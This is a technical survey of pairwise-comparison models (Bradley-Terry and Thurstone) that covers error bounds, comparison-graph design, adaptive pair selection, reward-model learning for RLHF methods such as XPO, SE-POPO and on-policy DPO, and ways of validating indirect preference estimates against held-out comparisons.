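The proof first sets a threshold at the median error, so at most half of the scores have errors above it. It then raises the threshold in steps proportional to e^κ × √(ln n / λ). With high probability, each step leaves at most a quarter of the remaining scores above the threshold, so none remain after about ln n steps. The same argument applies to errors below the median.

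This is an upper bound, and the actual error can be far smaller. For example, the three-step chain with a range of 8 and about 549 comparisons per link has a standard error of 0.3. Its λ is about 320, but the theorem requires a λ of 12 million, before multiplying by the unknown constant, so it guarantees nothing about this chain. If we ignored that requirement, the error formula would give about 270 log-odds units, again before multiplying by the constant.

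The theorem is more useful for choosing which links to add. Yang and Ma tested this on Arena votes for the 30 models with the most comparisons. They drew two sets of votes, each starting with ten random opponents per model. They then repeatedly added comparisons within fixed groups of three to the first set, and random pairings across all 30 models to the second. At 1,650 comparisons, every model had the same number of comparisons in both sets, but the median λ was 8 for the first and 95 for the second. Over 200 trials, the scores from the second set were closer to reference scores fitted to separate votes.

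### Only compared gaps need to be small

Each comparison of two options provides p(1 − p) of information, where p is the probability that one is preferred to the other. This quantity depends only on the gap between those two options. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) bases its theory on this quantity, so a wide gap between two options matters only if the design includes a direct comparison of them.

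Their first result bounds the probability that the data will fail Ford's condition, and an analyst can compute the bound before any judging. If λ₂, the spectral gap with each link weighted by its information, is at least 2 ln n for n options, the condition fails with a probability of at most 2/√n. If judges compare every pair of 1,000 options once, the result covers score ranges up to about 4.2, with a failure probability of at most about 6%. Ten comparisons per pair raise the limit to 6.6 but increase the total from about 500,000 comparisons to 5 million.

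A newer error bound can be much smaller than older ones when judges compare only similar options. In one example, the scores are evenly spaced and judges compare each option only with those at most W places away in the ranking. An earlier bound on the squared error, by Shah and colleagues, includes the factor e^(2κ), where κ is the range of the scores. The new bound replaces κ with the largest score gap between options that judges compare, which is κW/n for n options. With 100 options, κ = 8 and W = 10, that gap is 0.8, so the factor drops from 8.9 million to about 5.

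Both bounds also contain a factor of (n/W)³, so they grow when links are very short, the same trade-off as in the chain calculation. The new bound also uses a measure that counts large errors less heavily, growing in proportion to them instead of to their square. In simulations with 100 options and five comparisons per compared pair, the actual error grew much more slowly with the score range than the older bound did, and the new bound followed it more closely.

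*Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) gives a bound for each pair of options. When data are plentiful, the bound's main term is the square root of the pair's effective resistance, multiplied by logarithmic factors and e^(γ/2), where γ is the largest score gap between options that judges compare. The overall score range does not appear separately.

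Chen also asks how much accuracy we lose when judges can compare only near neighbours. Suppose n options stand in a line, all compared gaps are moderate, and each option meets those within r places of it. We can estimate the resistance between the two ends by cutting the line into blocks of about r options:

1. Adjacent blocks have about r² links between them, so crossing from one block to the next adds a resistance of about 1/r².
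2. There are n/r blocks to cross, which adds about n/r³ in total.
3. Each end option has about r links of its own, which adds about 1/r.

Once r reaches about √n, the crossings add no more error than the end links. Beyond that point, comparing the two ends of the line indirectly is almost as accurate as comparing neighbours. With 10,000 options, r would be about 100, so each option would be compared directly with at most 200 others. If the scores were evenly spread over a range of 8, the largest score gap between directly compared options would be 0.08.

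On a two-dimensional grid, the required radius is only about √(ln n), because there are many more routes between distant points than on a line. For 10,000 options, the radius is about 3, which gives each option 24 neighbours. The line is more relevant to extreme preferences, because an analyst who pairs options with similar scores is arranging them along a single scale.

These results require a large number of comparisons. For the line, r times the number of comparisons per link must exceed a constant times e^(5γ) × n × ln n. With 10,000 options and r = 100, that is more than 900 comparisons on each of about a million links, before multiplying by the constant. Chen attributes this condition to loose steps in the proof and offers another method that needs far fewer comparisons. This method divides the options into overlapping blocks, fits each block separately, and then shifts the blocks'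 scores until the options they share agree. Han and colleagues note that the conditions in Chen's general theorem can be hard to check for an arbitrary design. Their bound avoids those conditions, but it contains e^κ.

The choice of fitting method may matter too. Rank Centrality estimates each option's share of the walker's time and then takes a logarithm. If the range is 40, the weakest option's share is about 4 × 10^−18 of the strongest option's, so small that it can easily be lost to rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. Chen therefore expects maximum likelihood to do better when the range is wide but the gaps between compared options are all small.

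### Are the exponentials necessary?

Under Bradley-Terry, the exponential growth in the head-to-head table is unavoidable because of the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. A chain avoids this growth only by comparing different pairs of options. If every link joins a very strong option to a very weak one, the number of comparisons still has to grow with e^κ.

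No similar result shows that the e^(2κ) in Yang and Ma's condition is necessary. Their bound is close to the best possible for random graphs when the score range is fixed, but this doesn't establish how the error must grow with the range. Bong and Rinaldo make a similar point about Shah and colleagues' paper, where the upper bound grows faster with the range than the lower bound does.

The upper bounds based on information are better supported by lower bounds. Chen's main term matches the Cramér-Rao bound up to the factor e^(γ/2) and logarithmic factors. In *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, Li and Xu (2026) use the same information matrix to prove lower bounds that also hold for finite samples and biased estimators. They show that maximum likelihood reaches these bounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors, once there are enough comparisons. However, their lower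 bounds assume a bounded score range, so they don't show what happens as the range grows without limit.

An analyst planning a study can calculate the effective resistance from rough guesses of the scores. The theorems are mainly useful for deciding which links to add. Guarantees for learning reward models contain similar terms that grow exponentially with the reward range.

### Choosing the next pair from earlier results

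Comparing only similar options requires some idea of their scores beforehand. Adaptive methods instead estimate the scores as results come in. Most of these methods aim to find the best options or the right order, which takes far fewer comparisons than estimating log-odds precisely.

*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to find the best k options with a chosen probability of error, δ. An option far below the cutoff needs few comparisons, because the analyst only has to show that it doesn't belong in the top k. The hard pairs have one option just above the cutoff and one just below it.

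Their algorithm treats the choice of comparisons as a game. One player divides the comparisons among all pairs, and an opponent looks for the pair across the cutoff that the data could most easily have put in the wrong order. After each result, the algorithm does the following:

1. It refits the scores by maximum likelihood.
2. It stops if every way of swapping a pair across the cutoff fits the data much worse.
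3. Otherwise, it updates both players' strategies.
4. It compares the pair that has fallen furthest behind its planned share, and reserves some comparisons for exploring all pairs.

Any method that meets the error target δ needs at least about ln(1/δ)/Γ comparisons on average when δ is small, where Γ is the information per comparison that the best design provides against its hardest alternative. Goldberger and Rudi prove that their algorithm matches this lower bound, including the constant, as δ approaches zero.

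At practical error rates, a wide score range can still slow the algorithm down. In simulations with δ = 0.01 and random scores spread over a range of about 10, it stopped earlier than three competing methods. When the scores were spaced 0.1 apart, its stopping time kept rising as options were added, while the stopping times of two competitors did not. The stopping threshold includes a term proportional to the sum of the squared scores, which in this design grows roughly with the cube of the number of options. The algorithm remained competitive when the preferences satisfied strong transitivity but no set of scores fitted them.

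Schools and exam boards mark essays by using paired comparisons to rank them all. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, tested several rules for choosing the next pair on simulated data. When the judgements had low or moderate noise, choosing pairs by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, a rule that looks one comparison ahead produced better rankings by picking the pair expected to do most to separate the scores relative to their uncertainty.

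They also found that replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices had little effect on the ranking at moderate noise. The same proportion of random judgements would keep the options in order but badly distort estimates of extreme probabilities. A 99% preference would appear as 84%, and the estimated gap in log-odds would fall from 4.6 to 1.7.

Adaptive selection, which chooses pairs based on earlier results, can also make the results look more reliable than they are. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite assessment researcher Tom Bramley's warning that it biases the statistics and inflates the usual reliability score. They prove that their estimates converge to the true scores if the procedure sometimes picks a pair at random, but the estimates could still be biased in a small sample.

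Yang and Ma prove that the error bound can hold when some pairs are chosen after seeing earlier results. In their two-stage design, judges first complete a fixed set of comparisons. Someone who has seen the results, and perhaps the true scores, then chooses more pairs in any way, even to cause harm. If the first stage alone meets the theorem's condition on λ, the error bound holds for the combined data, with λ calculated from all the comparisons. The theorem covers one round of additions, so it doesn't directly apply to a procedure that chooses a new pair after every result. Yang and Ma leave the design of helpful adaptive strategies, and the error for a particular pair, to future work.

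For a single missing pair, a two-stage design is easy to run. A small first round gives rough scores for the intermediates. The analyst then picks a chain in which the stronger option wins about 92% of the time at each step, and uses most of the comparisons on that chain. Calculating the final estimate from the second round alone is safer, because chance results in the first round influenced the choice of chain.

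### The link function determines the chance of a rare upset

A chain can measure a wide score gap with few comparisons, but the chance of an upset between its two ends still has to be calculated from the link function. Suppose X beats Y 99% of the time and Y beats Z 99% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of X beating Z are 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1, so Z wins once in 9,802 comparisons. Under Thurstone's model, each adjacent pair has a score gap of 2.326 and the gaps sum to 4.653, so Z wins about once in 610,000 comparisons.

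| Preference on each of two links | Z beats X, Bradley-Terry | Z beats X, Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.90 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 193 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 9,802 | 1 in 610,000 |

The difference comes from the tails of the two curves. Under Bradley-Terry, once the gap is large, each extra unit makes an upset about 2.7 times rarer. Under the normal curve, each extra unit has a larger effect than the last. Going from a gap of 2 to 3 makes an upset 17 times rarer, and going from 4 to 5 makes it 110 times rarer.

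More comparisons on the two links would not resolve the disagreement between the models, because both fit any pair of observed shares exactly. With about 4,500 comparisons divided between the links, the Bradley-Terry estimate has a standard error of 0.3. Its 95% interval for Z's chance of winning runs from about 1 in 17,600 to 1 in 5,400, far from Thurstone's figure.

The choice of model has less effect on where to put intermediates. The most efficient step is one where the stronger option wins about 94% of the time under Thurstone's model and 92% under Bradley-Terry.

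Telling the two predictions apart requires many direct comparisons of X and Z. If 30,000 comparisons produced no upset, an analyst could reject the Bradley-Terry figure at the 5% level. Without that evidence, an analyst who needs the probability of an upset should report the estimates from both models. Strong transitivity implies only that Z beats X at most 1% of the time.

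## Reward models and the cost of a wide reward range

The methods so far give each option its own score, which we can estimate only after judges have compared that option with another. This doesn't work for chatbot answers. Judges typically see two answers to a prompt and choose one, so the comparison graph splits into thousands of separate pairs. Training then produces new answers that no judge has seen.

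A reward model can score those answers because it computes the reward from the text instead of storing one for each answer. It uses the same parameters for every answer, so training on a comparison for one prompt also changes the rewards of answers to other prompts.

In the early recipe that Lambert describes, developers take a language model that already follows instructions and train a copy of it to output rewards that fit people's choices. The original model then writes answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, the reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and the language model then trained on 31,000.

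### Predicting from shared features

The simplest reward model is linear. It describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and adds them up with fixed weights:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. In a neural network, the last layer computes this sum from features that the earlier layers produce. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses a linear model of this kind, which covers language models whose training changes only the last layer. The paper cites some evidence that training a whole network behaves similarly.

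Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that answer A is preferred to answer B are θ · (φ(A) − φ(B)), so each comparison gives information about the weights θ only in the direction of its own feature difference. If the feature difference of a pair that judges never compared is a linear combination of the differences in the data, enough comparisons determine its reward gap. Otherwise, every gap fits the data equally well.

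Suppose a model has two features, the number of correct points in an answer and its length in hundreds of words. On one prompt, judges compare two answers of equal length and prefer the one with an extra correct point 75% of the time. On another prompt, one answer has an extra correct point and is also 100 words longer, and judges prefer it 80% of the time. The log-odds are 1.099 for the extra point alone and 1.386 for the extra point plus the extra words, so the extra 100 words add 0.288.

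On a third prompt, answer A has one more correct point than answer B and is 100 words shorter. Nobody has compared either answer with any other. Their feature difference is (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so the predicted log-odds are 2 × 1.099 − 1.386 = 0.811, which gives a probability of 0.69 that A is preferred to B.

The multipliers also affect the error, because the variance of each observed log-odds is multiplied by the square of its multiplier. The two variances are 0.053 and 0.063, so the variance of the prediction is 4 × 0.053 + 0.063 = 0.276, which gives a standard error of 0.53 in log-odds. The 95% interval for p(A over B) runs from 0.45 to 0.86. One hundred direct comparisons would have given a standard error of about 0.22.

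With many comparisons and features, the same calculation becomes

variance of the predicted gap ≈ zᵀ H⁻¹ z, where H = Σ p_k(1 − p_k) x_k x_kᵀ

Here z is the feature difference of the pair we want to predict, and x_k and p_k are the feature difference and preference probability in comparison k. The score models of the earlier sections are the special case where every option has its own feature. The span condition then requires a path between the two options in the comparison graph, and the formula gives the effective resistance once we fix one score at zero.

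The span condition can fail even with a huge data set. If every answer with an extra correct point were also 100 words longer, all the feature differences would be multiples of (1, 1), and the data would determine only the sum of the two weights. A program that penalizes large weights would make the two weights equal and report p(A over B) as 0.5. A chatbot trained on those rewards would get the same reward for 100 words of padding as for another correct point.

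### Rewards for answers to different prompts

When judges only compare answers to the same prompt, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of features plus c(x), where c(x) can be any number for each prompt x. Changing c(x) does not affect the preference probabilities between answers to the same prompt, so the data cannot determine c(x).

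Direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model, has the same gap. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward for each answer can be calculated from how much more likely training has made that answer. If the chatbot is ideally trained, this implied reward equals the true reward minus a constant for the prompt.

Suppose a reward model gives 3 to a cake recipe and 1 to an explanation of tax law. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 2 implies a probability of 0.88 that people would prefer the recipe. The data don't support that figure, because it assumes that c(x) is the same for both prompts, and comparisons within prompts can't test this. The span condition doesn't reveal the problem, because the feature difference between the recipe and the explanation may well lie in the span.

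The missing constants don't matter when a chatbot is learning which answer to give to a particular prompt, and they cancel when we compare the average rewards of two chatbots on the same prompts. They do matter if a developer discards every answer with a reward below a fixed threshold, because that would also discard good answers to prompts with low constants. Ranking the answers within each prompt avoids this. Anyone who needs to compare answers across prompts has to ask judges to make some of those comparisons or to rate answers on a common scale.

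### Where the exponential factor comes from

As with the log-odds of a single link, we convert an error in a probability into an error in the reward gap by dividing by the slope of the link function:

error in the reward gap ≈ error in the probability / slope

Under Bradley-Terry, the slope is p(1 − p), which is close to e^−Δ when the reward gap Δ is large.

| Reward gap | Slope | Reward error if the probability is off by 0.01 percentage points |
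|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.3 |

Many proofs about reward learning first bound the error in the preference probabilities, since people's choices measure those directly. They then bound the error in the rewards by dividing by the smallest possible slope of the curve that maps reward gaps to probabilities. This multiplies the error by about e^R, where R is the reward range, the largest reward gap between answers to the same prompt.

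The division can overstate how many comparisons are needed. In the last section's head-to-head calculation, the number of comparisons, m, had to grow only as e^R, because the error in the observed share shrinks as the preference becomes more lopsided. A proof that allows the same probability error for every pair gives a reward error of about e^R/√m, so m has to grow as e^(2R) to keep that error fixed.

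The main bound in Xie and colleagues' paper is looser still. It contains the term e^(2R)/√T, where R is the reward range and T is the number of comparisons. Keeping this term constant requires T to grow in proportion to e^(4R), so each extra unit of reward range multiplies the required comparisons by about 55.

Newer bounds still contain a slope factor. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a linear reward for whole sequences of actions. Their bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning, contains the square root of 1/slope, where the slope is measured at the widest possible gap. The number of comparisons needed for a given average loss therefore grows with e^R. They explain that measuring uncertainty in the weights differently removes this factor at first, but the factor returns in the regret bound.

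Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that learning from preferences has nearly the same error rate as learning from numerical ratings, but their bound includes a constant that depends on the preference model and the range of possible rewards. They treat that constant as fixed, so the result doesn't show what happens as the range widens. Kim and colleagues' main theorem also has a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, which they later remove by assuming the range stays bounded.

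### A weak opponent hides improvement

Xie and colleagues called exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature" of the Bradley-Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) took this to be a conjecture that no algorithm could avoid the dependence, and set out to disprove that conjecture in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*.

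Both papers concern online training, in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers for people to compare. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, pairs an answer from the current chatbot with one from the initial chatbot. Chen and colleagues argue that such pairs become uninformative as training succeeds. Suppose the initial chatbot's answer to a prompt has a reward of 0, the current chatbot's answer has a reward of 6, and the best possible answer has a reward of 8. Against the initial answer, the current answer would win 99.75% of the time and the best answer 99.97%, a difference of only 0.2 percentage points. Against another answer with a reward of 6, the current answer would win 50% of the time and the best answer 88%.

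Intermediate options solve this problem in a fixed set, but here the algorithm has to produce them itself. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, does so by running a simpler procedure, POPO, several times against better and better opponents.

### How SE-POPO works

Within each run, every pair contains one answer from a comparison chatbot and one from the chatbot in training. After each batch of judgements, POPO looks for a reward function that fits the data well, adding an exploration bonus that favours functions under which the chatbot could still earn a very high reward. The bonus leads the chatbot to produce answers whose quality is uncertain. Without it, if the chatbot rarely writes a certain kind of answer, training may never reveal that people like it.

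XPO and similar methods base the bonus on the reward the chatbot could earn, whereas POPO bases it on the probability that the chatbot would beat the comparison chatbot, which is what the judgements measure. Chen and colleagues prove that with POPO, the chatbot's average win probability against the comparison chatbot falls short of the best possible by an amount of order √(d/T), apart from logarithmic factors and a small term for staying close to the initial chatbot. This expression contains the number of comparisons in the run, T, and the number of features in the preference model, d, but not the reward range.

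A small shortfall in win probability must still imply a small shortfall in reward, and whether it does depends on the opponent. Suppose the chatbot's answer is at most one unit better than the opponent's, so it wins at most 73% of the time. If the best answer would win more than 80% of the time, the shortfall in probability is at least five percentage points. The shortfall in reward can't exceed R, so it is at most 20R times the shortfall in probability. In the remaining cases, either the shortfall in probability is again at least five points, or all the rewards lie on the steep part of the curve, where the shortfall in reward is at most a constant times the shortfall in probability. The conversion factor is therefore a multiple of R instead of the exponential e^R.

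The initial chatbot usually isn't good enough to be that opponent, so SE-POPO improves the opponent step by step. Take R = 8:

1. In the first run, the opponent is the initial chatbot, whose answers may be up to 8 units below the best.
2. The best answers would beat such an opponent almost every time. A chatbot that nearly matches their win rate must win well over 73% of the time, so its answers are more than one unit better than the opponent's.
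3. The improved chatbot, now at most 7 units below the best on nearly all prompts, becomes the opponent for the next run.
4. After seven runs, the opponent is within one unit of the best, and an eighth run produces the final chatbot.

About R runs are therefore enough. Each run can fail on a share of prompts of order R√(d/T), which adds up to R²√(d/T) over R runs. Each failure adds at most R to the loss, so the expected loss is of order R³√(d/T). To keep this below ε, each run needs about dR⁶/ε² comparisons, or about dR⁷/ε² in total across all runs. The full bound also has logarithmic factors, including one for the number of candidate reward functions.

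Polynomial growth can still mean many comparisons. Doubling the reward range R multiplies SE-POPO's factor of R⁷ by 128. At R = 8, R⁷ is about 2.1 million, while XPO's corresponding factor, e^(4R), is about 79 trillion. But e^R is only about 3,000 at that range, and it stays below R⁷ until R reaches about 21. SE-POPO's guarantee is much better than XPO's, but this doesn't show that it needs fewer comparisons than every method whose number of comparisons grows exponentially with R.

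### What the bound assumes

Chen and colleagues' most important assumption is a linear preference model, in which the preference probability itself, not just the reward, is a weighted sum of d features of the two answers. Under Bradley-Terry with a linear reward, the probability is an S-shaped function of a weighted sum, which usually can't be rewritten as a weighted sum of a few features. A separate feature for every possible pair of answers would work, but d would then equal the number of pairs.

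For ten possible answers to one prompt, d would stay the same however wide the reward range became, so the theorem disproves the conjecture in such cases. For a reward model that shares a few features across countless answers, part of the effect of a wide range may show up in d instead of R. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm avoided the slope factor by assuming that the preference model is linear too. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of the theorem, which replaces d with a measure of how well errors on past comparisons limit errors on new ones. They don't show that this measure stays small for a linear reward as the range grows.

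The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that each update finds the exact optimum of the training objective. The penalty for moving away from the initial chatbot has to be weak, and the best chatbot can't be too far from the initial one. The last condition is fairly mild because the distance grows only logarithmically as the best answer becomes rarer in the initial chatbot's output. If the initial chatbot gives the best answer once in 22,000 tries, the distance is about 10.

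The guarantee covers the quality of the final chatbot's answers, but not the accuracy of the estimated preference probability for every pair of answers. The reward gap between a good answer and a terrible one may still be poorly estimated.

### Experiments with SE-POPO

Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO with XPO and iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus. They trained an open 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds and used an existing reward model instead of people to supply the preferences.

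| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts, same judge | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1 |

AlpacaEval 2 is a public benchmark in which a different language model judges the answers, and its length-controlled score corrects for that judge's tendency to favour long ones. The three methods were within one percentage point of each other on held-out prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, with the same reward model as judge. SE-POPO's clearest lead is on a public benchmark, but Chen and colleagues consider such benchmarks less informative because the judge changes between training and testing. They also used AlpacaEval results to choose the size of the bonus for both SE-POPO and XPO.

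The experiments don't test the bound. They used a simplified bonus, dropped it in the last round, and used the current chatbot as its own opponent instead of running POPO to completion against a fixed opponent. None of them varied the reward range.

A smaller test addresses the argument about weak opponents more directly. Chen and colleagues ran plain iterative DPO on pairs of answers, taking either both answers from the current chatbot or one each from the current and initial chatbots. After two rounds, the resulting chatbots beat the initial one almost equally often, 86.95% and 86.83% of the time, but the average reward was −3.35 with two current answers and −4.09 with one from each. This fits the theory, since similar win rates against a weak opponent are possible despite a clear difference in reward, but it is only one comparison on one model.

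### Answers that the initial chatbot rarely gives

Learning can take exponentially many comparisons even if no preference is extreme. Suppose the initial chatbot gives a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 tries. If judges compare 10,000 pairs of its answers, only about 20 pairs will include that kind of answer. Judges may find those choices fairly even, which would make each comparison informative, but there are too few of them.

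Coverage measures how well the chatbot that supplies the answers represents the chatbot we want. It depends on how far training is supposed to move the chatbot. Training usually maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of distance from the initial chatbot. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its initial probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward. As Foster and colleagues point out, training can therefore make an answer at most e^(R/β) times more likely, where R is the width of the reward range.

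The slope factor depends on R, but the limit on coverage depends on R/β, so either can be large while the other is small:

| Reward range R | Penalty weight β | Slope factor, 1/slope | Largest coverage factor, e^(R/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 22,000 |
| 8 | 8 | 3,000 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Kim and colleagues studied how coverage changes during training. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences and a chatbot whose log-odds between answers are linear in the answers' features. Their measure of coverage, C, is large when the target chatbot's answers vary in ways the sampled answers hardly do. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with the distance training has to move the chatbot's weights.

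Their lower bound applies when every comparison uses answers from the fixed initial chatbot. In that setting, any method needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons on the hardest problems to estimate the chatbot's weights to within ε. Poorer coverage therefore increases the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy.

On-policy DPO does better by collecting new answers after each update. The current chatbot writes a batch of answer pairs, judges compare them, and DPO fits the next chatbot. If each batch is larger than a threshold of order C, the first update makes useful answers more common, so the next batch is more informative. Kim and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches the ordinary sampling error of a batch. The total number of comparisons is of order M²/ε² or C ln(M/ε), whichever is larger, where M is their limit on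 the size of the weights.

With C = 22,000, M = 10 and ε = 0.1, a fixed initial chatbot would require about 2.2 million comparisons, while on-policy DPO would require about 100,000. These figures leave out constants and some logarithmic factors, so only the contrast is meaningful. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, batches can get smaller after the first one, until a large final batch. Kim and colleagues infer that training may benefit from more comparisons early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

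With fresh answers alone, the number of comparisons needed still depends on coverage, because the first batch comes from the initial chatbot. Kim and colleagues' other method removes this dependence. It draws half of its pairs from a fixed mixture of prompts and answers, chosen so that their features vary in every direction. Two rounds are then enough for a small ε, each with on the order of dM²/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features. However, the method requires an optimal mixture of answers for every prompt, which would be hard to calculate for all the texts a chatbot could write.

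None of these results shows the slope factor explicitly. Kim and colleagues assume that β is about 1/M, which keeps the true reward range bounded. They note that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice, but a small β limits the range only if M isn't too large. Without this assumption, the number of comparisons has an extra factor of up to e^(4βM).

A similar exponential appears in studies of greedy sampling, which always uses the best current estimate and adds no exploration bonus. The regret bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains e^(2η), where η is the inverse of the penalty weight. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes a factor measuring the complexity of the reward functions but keeps e^(2η). This exponential reflects how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, so it concerns coverage.

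### How the results can all be true

SE-POPO's polynomial bound seems to conflict with the worst-case results that Kim and colleagues cite. They summarize those results as showing that any learner, online or offline, needs exponentially many samples when it starts from a chatbot with poor coverage, but the theorems are narrower than that.

Xie and colleagues consider a prompt with two possible answers, where the initial chatbot almost never gives the better one. Online DPO may then fail to find the better answer for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/β, which is about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01. The theorem also holds for iterative and offline DPO. These methods find new answers only by chance, so the theorem does not cover methods with an exploration bonus.

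Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies to a much wider class of methods, but it concerns the number of answers a method must draw from the chatbot, and most of those answers need no judge. They state that good coverage isn't necessary for using feedback efficiently. Their algorithm draws many answers in its first phase and requests feedback only when a pair's feature difference is unlike those it already has. The number of draws grows with coverage, while the amount of feedback grows only polynomially. Their main analysis uses numerical rewards as feedback, so it doesn't involve the slope of a link function.

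| Result | What it counts | Reward range | What can make the cost exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, lower bound for DPO | Judged pairs | Fixed | A small β |
| Xie and colleagues, guarantee for XPO | Judged pairs | Can grow | The reward range |
| Foster and colleagues, lower bound | Answers drawn from the chatbot | Fixed at 1 | Poor coverage |
| Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO | Judged pairs | Bounded | Poor coverage at the start |
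| Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO | Judged pairs | Can grow | Possibly d |

XPO can avoid the exponential factor from poor coverage but keeps the slope factor, while on-policy DPO has an acceptable slope factor only because Kim and colleagues assume a bounded reward range. SE-POPO avoids both exponential factors in the number of judged pairs it needs, if d stays small. Its theorem doesn't count the computation needed to optimize the training objective, and the difficulty may reappear there. Foster and colleagues prove that methods which explore only by changing the training objective can't, in general, be efficient in both feedback and computation. SE-POPO appears to be such a method.

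When comparisons are collected to train a reward model, judges need to see answers from a better or more varied chatbot if good answers are rare in the data, and pairs that are closer in reward if one answer nearly always wins. Drawing both answers from the current chatbot often helps with both problems, but it relies on the link function being right for similar answers, and judges may favor one of these more consistently than the rewards imply. Before using a predicted preference, an analyst can calculate zᵀH⁻¹z from the features in the reward model's last layer. A large value means that the comparisons provide little information about that pair, even if the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

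## Testing the implied probabilities against real comparisons

We can't check an estimated preference probability against data if the two options were never compared. But we can take a pair that was compared, hide those direct comparisons, estimate the pair's preference probability from the remaining data, and check the estimate against the hidden results. If the estimates are inaccurate for such pairs, there is little reason to trust them for options that were never compared.

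### Hold out whole pairs

To test an indirect estimate of the preference between A and B, we have to remove every direct comparison of the two, fit the model to the remaining data, and see how well it predicts the removed votes. Setting aside a random fifth of the data, a common way to test statistical models, mostly doesn't test indirect estimates. If judges compared A with B 100 times and we set aside 20 of those votes, the other 80 still give the fit direct evidence about A and B.

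In the four-option data, removing the comparisons of A with B leaves one path between them, through D and C. Along that path, the odds of A beating B are 1.5 × 7.33 / 4 = 2.75, which implies that A wins 73.3% of the time. A actually won 75% of the removed comparisons.

With more options, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of pairs with enough comparisons to give reliable observed shares, and remove all of those comparisons.
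2. Check that the remaining data still meet Ford's condition.
3. Refit the scores and predict the removed results.
4. Repeat with other sets of pairs.

The held-out pairs should resemble the missing ones. Many of Arena's missing pairs consist of a retired model and one released later. Models that were compared directly were available at the same time and probably share many opponents. Good predictions for randomly chosen pairs are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on pairs connected only by a long chain of comparisons. A harder and more relevant test would hold out every comparison between two groups of models except those involving a few bridging models.

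Predictions are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, but moderate errors barely change the score. If A beats B 75% of the time, predicting 75% gives an average loss of 0.562, and predicting 65% gives 0.586, so it is worth checking separately whether the predictions are systematically too close to 50% or too extreme.

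Counting how often a fit predicts the right winner is an even weaker test. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words. It fitted a Thurstone model to a small part of the possible pairs, and the fit predicted choices in held-out pairs more accurately for more capable language models. This supports the order of the fitted scores, which the paper calls utilities, but hardly tests the spacing between them. Tripling every gap would turn a 60% preference into 78% without changing any predicted winner. The spacing matters here because the paper also used the utilities to work out how much of one good a language model would trade for another.

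Each pair was presented in both orders and the answers were averaged, so a model that always picks the first option appears exactly indifferent. A held-out test can't distinguish this habit from real indifference, because the habit affects the held-out answers too.

### Regress head-to-head results on indirect ones

A regression shows whether indirect estimates are too close to 50% or too extreme. For each pair that was compared directly and has opponents in common, we estimate the log-odds in two ways. The direct estimate uses the head-to-head data. For the indirect estimate, we take the first option's log-odds against each shared opponent, subtract the second option's, and average the differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. No comparison is used in both estimates for the same pair.

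We then plot the head-to-head log-odds against the indirect log-odds for every pair and fit a straight line through the origin. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the slope should be 1. A slope of 1.2 means the real log-odds are 20% further from zero than the indirect estimates. A slope below 1 means the indirect estimates are too extreme.

Sampling error in the indirect estimates also lowers the slope. Suppose the true gaps vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the indirect estimates have a standard error of 0.25. The slope would then be about 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.25²) = 0.8 even if the model were exactly right. An analyst who finds a slope below 1 should check how precise the indirect estimates are before concluding that the model is wrong.

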